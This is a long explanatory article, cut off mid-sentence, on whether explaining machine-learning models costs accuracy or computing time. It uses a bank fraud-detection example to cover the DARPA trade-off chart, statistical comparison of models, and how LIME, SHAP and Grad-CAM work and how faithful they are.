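# Does explaining a machine-learning model make it less accurate or more expensive?

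## What an explanation of a model is, and why it might cost accuracy

In machine learning, an explanation of a model is an account, meant for a person, of why the model gave a particular output. Most predictive models return only a number or a label, which somebody (a loan officer, a radiologist, an intelligence analyst) then has to act on. The field of explainable AI, or XAI, develops explanation methods, which are procedures for producing explanations. Researchers disagree about the drawbacks. Many believe that a model people can understand will predict less accurately than one they cannot. Explanations can also take more computing time than the prediction alone.

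Suppose a bank wants to stop fraudulent card payments. Its engineers collect a few million old payments, each labeled fraudulent or genuine once that was known, and describe each one by features such as the amount, the hour, the merchant's country and whether the customer's phone is new to the account. Training is an automatic search for the internal numbers, or parameters, that bring the model's scores as close as possible to those labels. The parameters then stay fixed, and the model is a function that takes in a payment and returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank holds every payment that scores above 0.8, and an analyst, who is the end user, reviews each one and decides whether to release it. The analyst wants to know why a particular payment scored 0.87.

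### Black-box and interpretable models

The analyst could work that out unaided if the model were interpretable, meaning simple enough in form for a person to follow. For example, a decision tree of six yes-or-no questions (is the amount over €500? is the phone new?) fits on one sheet of paper, and anyone can trace a payment from the top question down to its score. A large neural network is a black-box model, because the engineers can print all of its millions of parameters and still not know where the 0.87 came from. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies "black box" to formulas that a company keeps secret, but secrecy doesn't affect accuracy, since publishing a formula doesn't change its predictions.

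Larger models are harder to follow. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) adds two other factors. The first is how a model represents what it has learned. Each question in a decision tree is about something a person can name, while a network spreads what it has learned over many units. The second is how the model combines features. In a linear model each feature contributes separately to the score, but in a network the effect of a new phone may depend on the hour, the country and every other feature. The type of model alone doesn't determine whether a person can follow it, because a tree that grows large enough becomes unreadable. An analyst would learn little from one with 5,000 branches.

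Requiring a model to be readable might make it less accurate because it rules out most of the functions a computer could otherwise have chosen. If the set F of functions a big network can represent contains the set G of six-question trees, then the best function in F is at least as good as the best in G, and it will be better where fraud shows only in the joint pattern of forty features. Crook and colleagues note that in image recognition and language, networks that find their own features replaced hand-designed features after decades of work on them. They think it unlikely that simpler methods could have learned the patterns that matter there.

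But the inequality is about the best function, and the bank gets only the function its search finds in a finite sample. A more flexible model has more room to fit the accidents of that sample. So the argument gives a reason to expect a loss of accuracy but doesn't prove that there is one. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, know of no proof. They contrast this with algorithmic fairness, where an impossibility theorem establishes a conflict between two statistical measures of fairness. They think a similar theorem would be hard to prove here because accuracy has a narrow definition (roughly, how close predictions come to the truth on data held back from training), while interpretability is vague and its meaning shifts with the context.

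### Four ways to get an explanation

All of that concerns replacing one kind of model with another, which is one of four ways to obtain an explanation. Only some of the four can change the bank's predictions.

The bank can keep its network and compute an explanation after each prediction, which is called a post-hoc explanation. A common form is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. For example, the new phone added 0.30 to this payment's score, the amount added 0.22, and the customer's long history subtracted 0.05. Other methods train a surrogate model, an interpretable model that copies the network's outputs, and show it to the analyst while the network keeps scoring payments. Neither approach changes the network's parameters, so every payment gets the same score as before and the model's accuracy stays the same. *Improving Explanations*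 (2026) makes the same point about SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, three well-known post-hoc methods, but adds that explanations drawn from a surrogate model may be less faithful. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and it can be poor even when accuracy is unchanged. Producing the explanation also takes extra time, memory or energy, which is called explanation overhead.

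The bank can instead replace the network with an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree trained on the old payments, or the surrogate. Any prediction can then change, for better or worse, even if overall accuracy stays the same. If the network and the tree each misjudge 100 payments out of 10,000, they may disagree on as many as 200, so different customers would have their cards blocked.

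Changing the training keeps the network but makes it a different network. Ordinary training minimises a prediction loss, a number that grows as the scores stray from the truth. The engineers can add an explanation loss, which grows when the model's explanations lack some property they want (resting on only a few features, say), and minimise

prediction loss + λ × explanation loss.

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the search accepts a worse fit to the old payments in order to get explanations of the desired kind. It arrives at different parameters, so the predictions can change. If the search always finds the best parameters, the fit to the old payments can only stay the same or get worse. On new payments, the extra term might reduce accuracy, or it might improve it by keeping the model from relying on a coincidence in the old ones.

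Last, the bank can give the payment to a large language model and ask for a verdict with written reasoning. The model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If the reasoning comes first, it can change the verdict. If the verdict comes first, the reasoning can't change it, but the request for an explanation still can, because the request is part of the text the model works from. Written reasoning, like a feature attribution, can also be unfaithful.

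### The DARPA chart

Except for post-hoc explanations, then, the cost in accuracy is a matter for measurement. The best-known picture of the trade-off contains none.

The belief is older than the picture. Breiman (2001), a statistician, listed "the conflict between simplicity and accuracy" among the main lessons of the machine-learning methods then spreading outside statistics. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, trace the habit of ranking algorithms this way to a 2013 statistics textbook, which set interpretability against flexibility, the range of shapes a model can take. Later writers replaced flexibility with accuracy, which changed the claim, because a flexible model can still predict badly.

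The familiar version of this idea comes from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. In a call for proposals published on 10 August 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asserted "an inherent tension between machine learning performance (predictive accuracy) and explainability". The next day the programme's manager, Gunning, showed prospective bidders a chart with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). It included about fifteen kinds of learning technique, ranging from deep learning, shown as accurate but hard to explain, to decision trees, shown as easy to explain but less accurate. The explainability axis was marked "notional", and the chart had no scale and plotted no measurements.

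The chart was reasonable for a briefing slide. It appeared beside the programme's aim of creating techniques that would be more explainable and still perform well, so bidders could see where the agency thought the field stood and where it wanted the field to go. The agency suggested three strategies: altering how deep networks learn (changed training), developing interpretable models (replacement), and inferring an approximate, explainable model from a black box's behaviour (post-hoc explanation). It used the same chart for all three, although the third doesn't change the black box or its accuracy if the approximation is used only for explanation.

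DARPA's own people continued to label the figure "notional". The label appears in the November 2017 programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 magazine article by Gunning and Aha, calls the figure a "notional graph" and softens the claim, saying only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. A later presentation by DARPA's Matt Turek kept the word "notional" and dated the techniques "circa 2016". But the caption in the 2019 article omits the word, so the figure would look like a finding if reprinted with that caption.

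Rudin, who argues that the trade-off is often a myth, objected that nobody had generated the DARPA chart from data and that its axes were not quantified. (Rudin credits the chart to the call for proposals, but it is not among the call's six numbered figures.) Other writers drew their own versions. Herm and colleagues merged several of these into one ordering by assumed performance, with explainability in the reverse order. From highest performance to lowest, it lists deep neural networks, ensembles (models that pool many smaller models), support vector machines, decision trees and linear regression. The versions agree closely, but this is weak evidence, because authors who take an ordering from one another will agree whether or not it is right. Herm and colleagues call the versions subjective because nobody had validated them on real data or with end users, and note that authors still commonly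 cite them as motivation. The works they list as offering such orderings include Rudin's paper, which reprinted the DARPA chart to call it fictional.

Crook and colleagues reported in 2023 that the literature often takes the trade-off for granted, citing a 2018 survey, a 2019 article by Gunning and colleagues, and a 2020 review. They also name researchers who doubt the trade-off, and they think both sides oversimplify the matter.

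Some recent papers still present accuracy and interpretability as a trade-off, despite the criticism. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donor kidneys, begins its discussion with "It is well-known that interpretability comes at a cost", though it then measures that cost in its own case. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), on medical images, includes a figure headed "Accuracy vs Interpretability". *Improving Explanations* calls the existence of the trade-off contentious.

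### Which model, and performance at what

Crook and colleagues define the claim as saying that, for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and raising its explainability lowers its performance. Because this covers only some tasks, the claim could still be true if a small decision tree matched a neural network on a fraud dataset. Likewise, an image dataset on which every tree fails would not establish the claim for fraud. The DARPA chart doesn't specify a task, so readers can easily assume it applies to all of them.

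They then account for development time. A readable model that predicts well may exist but take months to find, so they restate the trade-off as holding for a given amount of time. A team with more time may improve both readability and accuracy. For a fair comparison, if the bank spends half a year refining the features for its tree, it should allow the same effort for its network and for explaining that network.

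A comparison between a tree and a network also has to specify which algorithm built the tree. Rudin asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep-learning model from 2018. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) says Breiman's old verdict on trees, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, has the same weakness. Breiman was grading trees built by CART, which uses rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree. A bank that tests its network against a CART tree therefore measures the accuracy lost by using CART, which may differ from the accuracy lost by requiring a readable model.

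"Performance" also needs defining. Over a month of payments, the bank's overall accuracy, its precision (the share of held payments that were really fraudulent) and its recall (the share of frauds it held) can move in different directions. The analyst also still makes the final decision. If an explanation helps the analyst catch the model's mistakes, the bank could accept a weaker model and still make better decisions. Grote and Buchholz suggest that an expert and a readable model might together outperform a stronger opaque one, though they are cautious about whether the empirical studies support this. DARPA planned from the start to measure both the model's predictive accuracy and the effect of its explanations on how well users did their tasks.

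Even a clear gap in accuracy may not amount to a trade-off. Grote and Buchholz argue that a trade-off exists only if the two goals conflict and choosing between them is hard. Their example of an easy choice is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. On one natural reading, its only purpose is prediction, and researchers then check its outputs by experiment, so the more accurate model is the better one. The bank's choice is harder because an analyst must decide whether to release the payment.

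## How a performance cost is measured

Suppose the bank has trained an explainable version of its fraud model (model B) and wants to know whether it catches fraud as well as the current one (model A). The engineers run both on 1,000 old payments that were not used to train either model, 100 of them fraudulent, and count each model's correct and incorrect predictions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
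| Frauds held | 80 | 65 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 35 |
| Genuine payments held | 40 | 20 |
| Genuine payments released | 860 | 880 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| Recall | 80% | 65% |
| F1 | 0.727 | 0.703 |

### Accuracy, precision, recall and AUC

Accuracy is the share of all payments that the model gets right, which for model A is (80 + 860) / 1,000. Its precision is 80 out of the 120 payments it held, and its recall is 80 out of the 100 frauds.

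Model B misses 15 more frauds than model A but is more accurate, because it holds 20 fewer genuine payments and accuracy counts both errors as equally bad. (A model that held no payments would still be 90% accurate.) The errors aren't equally bad for the bank. If a missed fraud costs €500 and a needless review costs €10, model A's errors cost €10,400 and model B's cost €17,700. In a study that reported only accuracy, explainability would appear to have improved the model.

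F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Here it falls slightly, but its fixed weighting of precision and recall may not match the bank's costs either.

All four measures depend on the threshold, the score above which the bank holds a payment. Suppose model B ranks payments in the same order as model A but gives them all somewhat lower scores. At a threshold of 0.8, the bank will hold fewer payments with model B, and recall will be lower. The bank could restore the lost recall by lowering the threshold, so explainability would not have made the model any worse.

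The usual check for this is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the two models in the case just described would have the same AUC. But AUC averages over thresholds the bank would never use, such as one that holds half of all payments. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026) consider AUC without a stated threshold insufficient for clinical decisions, because a missed tumour and a false alarm have different consequences. A study of performance cost therefore needs both AUC and the precision and recall at a threshold somebody would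 use.

### Variance between runs

Some of the gap between two models' scores is due to chance. Suppose model A also held every payment that model B held. Then the models disagree on 35 payments, and model B is right about 20 of them and model A about 15. A fair coin tossed 35 times gives a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the half-point rise in accuracy could easily be chance. The fall in recall is much less likely to be chance, because model B is wrong in all 15 disagreements about frauds.

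Training also adds random variation. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) lists the sources: the order in which the algorithm sees the training cases, the random starting values of the parameters, the search for good settings and, above all, how the cases are split between the training set and the test set. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so engineers can measure this variance by repeating the training with different seeds.

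Suppose the bank trains another explainable version and the current model five times each, using the same five seeds. The differences in accuracy, explainable minus current, are −0.4, +0.2, −0.7, −0.1 and +0.3 percentage points. Their mean is −0.14 and their standard deviation is 0.42. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.19. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, or about ±0.5 points.

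These runs don't settle whether there is a performance loss, because the interval runs from about −0.66 to +0.38 points, which includes both zero and a loss of half a point. If the mean and the spread stayed the same, the bank would need about 37 seeds before the interval excluded zero. It would be more practical for the bank to decide beforehand how large a loss it can tolerate. Five seeds are enough to rule out a loss of more than one point, but not a loss of more than half a point.

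The engineers compared the models seed by seed, which is a paired comparison. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, gives the reason in one line of algebra. If X and Y are the two models' scores, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

When two models tend to score high or low on the same runs, the covariance of their scores is positive and the difference between them varies less. For example, if each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 0.85, about twice the 0.42 in the paired runs. Pairing helps only to the extent that the two scores move together, which is more likely when the runs also share a data split than when they share only a seed.

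Du's experiments also show why a single run is weak evidence. In one experiment on images with unreliable labels, softening the training labels slightly appeared to raise accuracy by 1.88 points in a single run. Over three paired seeds, the mean gain was 1.02 points, with an interval from −1.26 to +2.25.

Du's own test never found a statistically significant gain with three seeds, and it couldn't have. The test repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and counts how often the flipped mean is at least as far from zero as the real one. Three differences have only eight sign patterns, and two of them (the real one and its mirror image) always count, so the p-value can't fall much below 0.25. Du suggests that the procedure can detect moderate effects from five seeds, but the p-value still can't fall much below 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. In practice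 the test needs at least six seeds. The t interval above avoids this limit by assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution, which five numbers are too few to check.

Seeds alone leave out the largest source of variance on Eve and colleagues' list, the split of the data. The remedy is to split the data many times, train and test on each split, and average, which is a form of cross-validation. But the splits reuse the same cases and so aren't independent. If one split's score has variance σ² and two splits' scores have covariance τ, the average over K splits has variance

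σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K.

The first part shrinks as K grows, but the second approaches τ, which further splitting can't remove. A common approximation puts τ at σ² times the share of the data held out for testing. With a fifth held out, 20 splits would reduce the variance to 0.24σ², while 20 independent tests would reduce it to 0.05σ². An ordinary t-test on the 20 scores would therefore give an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Splitting repeatedly is still worth the computing time. Eve and colleagues found that it helps more than the approximation predicts. On real data, 20 splits reduced the noise from testing as much as multiplying the size of the test set by up to about 11 would have.

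### Comparisons over many datasets

All this concerns one bank's payments. Showing that an explanation method reduces accuracy in general requires testing it on many datasets and treating each dataset as one observation. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) sets out the tests that many researchers still use for this. Averaging accuracy across datasets is a poor way to compare methods, because a two-point difference may not mean the same thing on an easy dataset as on a hard one, and one extreme result can dominate the average.

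Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. The test ranks the differences between the methods on each dataset by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of each method's wins separately. Demšar's example uses 14 datasets to compare a decision-tree algorithm, C4.5, at a fixed setting with the same algorithm after tuning one parameter. The tuned version had the higher AUC on ten datasets, the lower on two, and tied on two. Its ranks added up to 93, against 12 for the untuned version. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant at the 5% level when the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the tuning helped.

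For three or more methods, researchers usually begin with the Friedman test. They rank the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and average each method's ranks. The test gives the probability of average ranks this far apart if all the methods were equally good. It doesn't identify which methods differ. For that, the Nemenyi test supplies a critical difference,

CD = q √(k(k + 1) / 6N),

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q is a constant from a table. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least CD apart.

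Demšar compared four versions of C4.5 on the 14 datasets and got average ranks of 3.14, 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96. The Friedman test found a significant difference among them, but the Nemenyi test couldn't identify which versions differed. It corrects for comparing all six possible pairs, which put the critical difference at 1.25, and the best and worst versions were only 1.18 apart. When Demšar compared the other three versions only with plain C4.5, the threshold fell just below 1.18, so the gap between plain C4.5 and the best version was significant. Studies of explainability often have an obvious baseline, the same model without explanations. Researchers who commit in advance to comparing everything only with that baseline can detect smaller drops in performance from the same data.

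Ranks also discard the size of a difference, which is needed to measure how much performance is lost. In *MARS*, Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026) criticize ranking for giving a win of 0.01% the same weight as a win of 50%. In one of their invented examples, a method wins by 0.0001 on 30 datasets but scores 0.15 on ten others where its rival scores 0.90. The standard diagram of average ranks still puts it first. They propose weighting the ranks by the size of the gaps. A simpler precaution is to publish the differences alongside the test results.

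### Accuracy against an explanation score

If explanations are scored as well as predictive performance, each combination of model and explanation method can be plotted as a point on a chart, with performance on one axis and the explanation score on the other. One combination dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The combinations that no other combination dominates form the Pareto front. Along the front, any gain on one axis means a loss on the other. The DARPA chart shows this kind of trade-off, but nobody measured it.

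Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) did this in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* for models that use admission notes to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They used two methods to score feature attributions, which here give each word a number.

Infidelity measures faithfulness. The researchers add random noise to the input and use the attributions to predict how much the model's output should change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, so lower is better. The local Lipschitz score measures stability. The researchers replace about a tenth of the words with similar ones, recompute the attributions, and divide the change in the attributions by the change in the input. The score is the largest ratio they find, so a high score means that two nearly identical notes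 can get very different explanations.

| Model and explanation | AUC (%) | Infidelity | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird, integrated gradients | 83.59 | 0.0344 | 21.5 |
| BigBird, saliency | 83.59 | 0.0643 | 32.8 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 81.07 | 0.0018 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression, true contributions | 81.07 | 0.0019 | 1.84 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 79.30 | 0.0006 | 0.11 |
| Explainable boosting machine, SHAP | 76.50 | 0.0033 | 0.40 |

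BigBird is a large neural network for long texts. Integrated gradients and saliency both measure how sensitive its output is to each word. Logistic regression adds up one weighted contribution per word. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and an explainable boosting machine adds up one learned curve per feature.

Three combinations of model and explanation method are on the Pareto front: BigBird with integrated gradients, logistic regression with SHAP, and the random forest with SHAP. Moving from BigBird to logistic regression lowers AUC by 2.5 points and cuts infidelity about 19-fold, which looks like a measured trade-off. The random forest has a higher AUC and better explanation scores than the explainable boosting machine, even though people can read the boosting machine's curves but not a forest.

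There is reason to distrust the explanation scores. Logistic regression is simple enough that its true contributions are known exactly, yet these scored slightly worse on infidelity than SHAP's approximation of them, and more than four times worse on stability. An exact explanation should not score worse than an approximation of it on a test of faithfulness. Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result surprising and want better ways of applying the measure to text. They also computed the stability (Lipschitz) scores on only 35 documents and infidelity on 100. The scores may not be comparable across models either, because the noise and distances were in word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) for BigBird and in weighted word counts for the other models. Logistic regression's lower AUC on this task is a straightforward result, though it comes without a measure of variance,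 but it is much less certain how much better its explanations are. Neither explanation score involves a reader, so tests with people are a separate matter.

### Two weak designs

Brak and colleagues reviewed 213 studies that apply machine learning to brain-tumour scans. Sixty-one reported a Dice score, which measures the overlap between a model's outline of the tumour and an expert's (the same as F1 computed over the points of the image). The six studies that used an explanation method averaged 0.916, and the 55 that didn't averaged 0.891. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares two separate groups by rank, gave p = 0.498, so a gap this large would not be unusual if explanations made no difference.

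The two groups of studies also differ in the scans, the part of the tumour they outline, the preparation of the images and the team, so this comparison can't establish that explainability leaves accuracy unaffected. Brak and colleagues suspect that groups who work on explainability also do stronger work overall, which would hide any loss of accuracy. One of the six studies reported 0.989, and the other five average about 0.90. The review's regression, which adjusts for year, sample size and number of scan types, estimates the effect of explainability at +0.030, with a 95% interval from −0.043 to +0.104, so the data are compatible with a loss of about four points of Dice or a gain of about ten.

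A more basic problem is that the explanation methods the review names are mostly Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which are post-hoc and can't change a model's outlines. If a study used one of these, the explanation had no effect on its Dice score, so any difference from other studies' scores must come from something else. The comparison shows that some models with explanations score very well, but it can't show how the explanations affected their scores.

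An ablation is a better design because it compares the same system with and without a component. *GTGO-driven joint task offloading and resource allocation with explainable AI* (Moudgil, Rani and Khan, 2026) does this for a program that decides which computing tasks a car should hand to nearby cars or roadside servers. The program is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 50 candidate plans and repeatedly recombines the best ones. Its explanation module scores how much each decision contributed to the result. In a simulation with 30 cars, the program took 4.4 seconds without the module and 4.8 seconds with it, an overhead of 9%. The quality of the plan, called system welfare, was 59.4 without the module and 59.8 with it.

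The simulation settings were the same both times, so, unlike in the brain-tumour review, differences between teams or datasets can't be the cause. But Moudgil and colleagues report no spread or statistical test for the comparison. They average their main results over 50 runs but don't say whether they did so here. It is also hard to believe that the module produced the slightly better plan. They describe it as an analysis that happens after the optimisation. In their listing of the algorithm, it runs in every generation but only stores its scores, and the step that selects the next plans doesn't use them. Under either description, the module can't improve the plan. If so, the gain of 0.4 comes from the random numbers and gives a rough idea of how much results can differ by chance.

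The extra time is more believable, since additional computation takes time. But the 0.4-second figure is for one problem size, and it would depend on whether the module runs once at the end or a hundred times along the way. The benefit isn't measured, and the table only lists interpretability as "High" with the module and "None" without it.

### What a sound comparison holds fixed

Both versions should use the same training cases and the same test cases, prepared in the same way, and should be tuned with equal effort. In Demšar's example, tuning a single parameter raised AUC by as much as 0.063 on one dataset, so a researcher who tunes the black box but leaves the readable model at its default settings can create an apparent performance cost of that size. Eve and colleagues treat tuning as part of the method being compared, provided that it uses only the training data.

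Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) set a good example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, giving every method up to 50 trial settings per search, a limit of 6,000 seconds, and one processor core. They split each dataset four ways and reported training time separately from predictive performance. The time limit can still decide the result, because a slow method may run out of time before it has tried all 50 settings. When Naylor and colleagues gave an algorithm that searches for optimal decision trees one hour on the hospital notes, it reached an AUC of 51%, barely better than guessing and worse than an ordinary tree. That result reflects the search and its time limit, and is weak evidence of how well a readable tree could do. Billa and colleagues also included no black-box model, so their benchmark can rank interpretable methods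 but can't by itself show how much performance is lost by using one instead of a black box.

The bank should train both versions with the same six or more seeds on several data splits, and publish every difference along with the mean. It should choose the threshold on data set aside for that purpose, before looking at the test payments, and report precision and recall at that threshold as well as AUC. The plan should also state the largest loss the bank would accept, because otherwise "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few runs.

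Training, prediction and explanation each need their own time figure, because the bank does them on different occasions. It may retrain the model overnight once a month. It makes a prediction for every payment, while the customer waits. It needs an explanation only for the payments an analyst will review. If an explanation takes half a second, explaining all 1,000 test payments would take more than eight minutes, while explaining the 120 that model A held would take one minute.

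## Explaining a finished model: what stays the same and what can go wrong

Suppose the bank keeps model A and computes an explanation for each of the 120 payments that the model held. Its engineers would probably use LIME or SHAP. If the model worked on images, such as scanned cheques, they might use Grad-CAM. All three methods start from a trained model, but they use different information from it.

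### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure. For the payment that scored 0.87, it would go like this:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the payment, each with some features changed at random. (With a text, the method deletes words. With an image, it greys out patches.)
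2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original payment.
4. Fit a linear model g, limited to a handful of features, that minimises Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's score, and π(z) is the weight.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME uses only the model's scores, so it works on any model the engineers can query. But g describes the model only near this one payment. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly non-linear even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

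### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which divides the gap between a payment's score and the model's average score among the features. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

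where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the output moves when feature i is revealed, and average over every possible order.

A model with two features might output 0.2 when neither feature is known, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 0.8 with both.

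| Order of revealing | First feature adds | Second feature adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Second, then first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The contributions sum to 0.6, the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that always sum correctly, assign zero to an absent feature, and never reduce a feature's contribution when the model changes to depend on it more.

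Most models can't run with features missing, so SHAP fills in each unknown feature with values from other payments, called background data, and averages the resulting scores. An older method, Shapley regression values, trained a separate model for every set of features, which would mean more than a trillion models for forty features. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, runs the existing model on a sample of these sets and estimates each feature's contribution by weighted linear regression, much as LIME does.

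### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on image networks and needs access to their insides. A convolutional layer in such a network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where in the image some learned pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the gradient of a class score (for "dog", say) with respect to every number in the last layer's maps. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. Averaging the gradients over map k gives its weight αₖ, and the explanation is a heat map,

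max(0, Σ αₖ Aᵏ),

where Aᵏ is the k-th map. For VGG-16, a standard image network, the heat map is only 14 squares by 14, so the software stretches it over the photograph. Training computes gradients too, but uses them to change the parameters. Grad-CAM uses them to draw the heat map and then discards them.

An earlier method, CAM, had to replace some of a network's layers and retrain it before it could draw its heat maps. Selvaraju and colleagues compared CAM with Grad-CAM on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The original VGG-16 network ranked the wrong label first on 30.38% of images, with or without Grad-CAM, while the version rebuilt for CAM did so on 33.40%. Grad-CAM avoids this three-point increase in error because it doesn't change the network.

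### Why the predictions stay the same

LIME and SHAP read the model's outputs, and Grad-CAM reads its internal values and gradients. None of them writes anything to the model, so precision, recall and AUC stay the same along with accuracy. Training time doesn't change either, because training is over before the explaining starts. (The explanations take computing time of their own.)

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested whether explaining a finished model changes it. Patel trained a random forest to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The forest had an accuracy of 86.3%, a precision of 77.4% and a recall of 59.3%. Patel recorded a hash of the forest, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the trees' splits or leaf values change, and found that it was the same after thousands of SHAP and LIME explanations.

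### Errors in the explanation

A post-hoc method still approximates the model it explains, and its errors end up in the explanation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes how well the model approximates the world (accuracy) from how well the explanation approximates the model (faithfulness).

Even exact Shapley values don't show whether features interact. Suppose a second model outputs 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 in the four situations in the example above. Its contributions are also 0.4 and 0.2. In the second model the two features act independently, while in the first they add an extra 0.2 when both are known. An analyst who sees only the contributions can't tell which model produced them.

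The altered inputs are another source of error. Mixing one payment's features with another's can produce a payment that could never occur, such as one from a 19-year-old customer with a 30-year history at the bank. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its scores for them may not be sensible, yet those scores affect the explanation. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that someone could exploit this to make the LIME and SHAP explanations of a biased model look harmless.

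Readers can't be relied on to notice when an explanation is wrong. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) draws on an established distinction between plausibility, which means looking reasonable to a person, and faithfulness, which means accurately reflecting how the model reached its decision. If the explanation for a blocked payment is that the phone was new, the analyst will probably find it plausible whether or not the phone affected the decision.

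### Measuring faithfulness

Nobody can directly see a black-box model's true reasons, so researchers test explanations by changing inputs and watching the output. Infidelity, described earlier, is one such measure. Another is sufficiency, the drop in the model's score when only the features named in the explanation are kept, where a small drop is good. A third is comprehensiveness, the drop when those features are deleted, where a large drop is good. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

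The bank could easily run into this. Suppose a new phone or a foreign merchant is enough to bring a payment's score to 0.80, and having both makes no difference. A large amount scores 0.30 by itself and adds 0.07 when either of the others is present. The payment has all three features, so it scores 0.87. One explanation of that score names the phone and another names the amount.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
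|---|---|---|
| New phone | 0.87 − 0.80 = 0.07 | 0.87 − 0.87 = 0 |
| Large amount | 0.87 − 0.30 = 0.57 | 0.87 − 0.80 = 0.07 |

The phone scores higher on sufficiency, and the amount scores higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting the phone still leaves the foreign merchant. Neither result is wrong, since the measures test different claims. Sufficiency tests whether a feature was enough, and comprehensiveness tests whether it was needed. A claim that an explanation method is "faithful" therefore means little without the name of the measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure has to be justified by the setting. They study US consumer credit, where a lender must list the principal reasons for turning somebody down.

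LIME does well on some tests and badly on others. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features LIME should find. It found over 90% of them on average. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used explanations as rules for making predictions on three credit datasets. It counted a false positive when an applicant fit an explanation for a positive prediction but got a negative one from the model. LIME's false positive rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. This is a harsh test, because LIME is meant only to describe the model near one case. But a customer who reads "you were refused because your income is under €30,000" will naturally take it as a rule.

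### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, looked for "explanatory inversion", a kind of unfaithfulness in which the explanation rationalises the output instead of showing how the inputs led to it.

In their main experiment, they generated data from a known formula in which only two of six features mattered, then trained a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network on it. In the test data only, they replaced one of the useless features with a noisy copy of the correct answer. Because that feature was useless during training, the models should not have learned to rely on it, and a good explanation should have given it little weight.

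Their inversion score is

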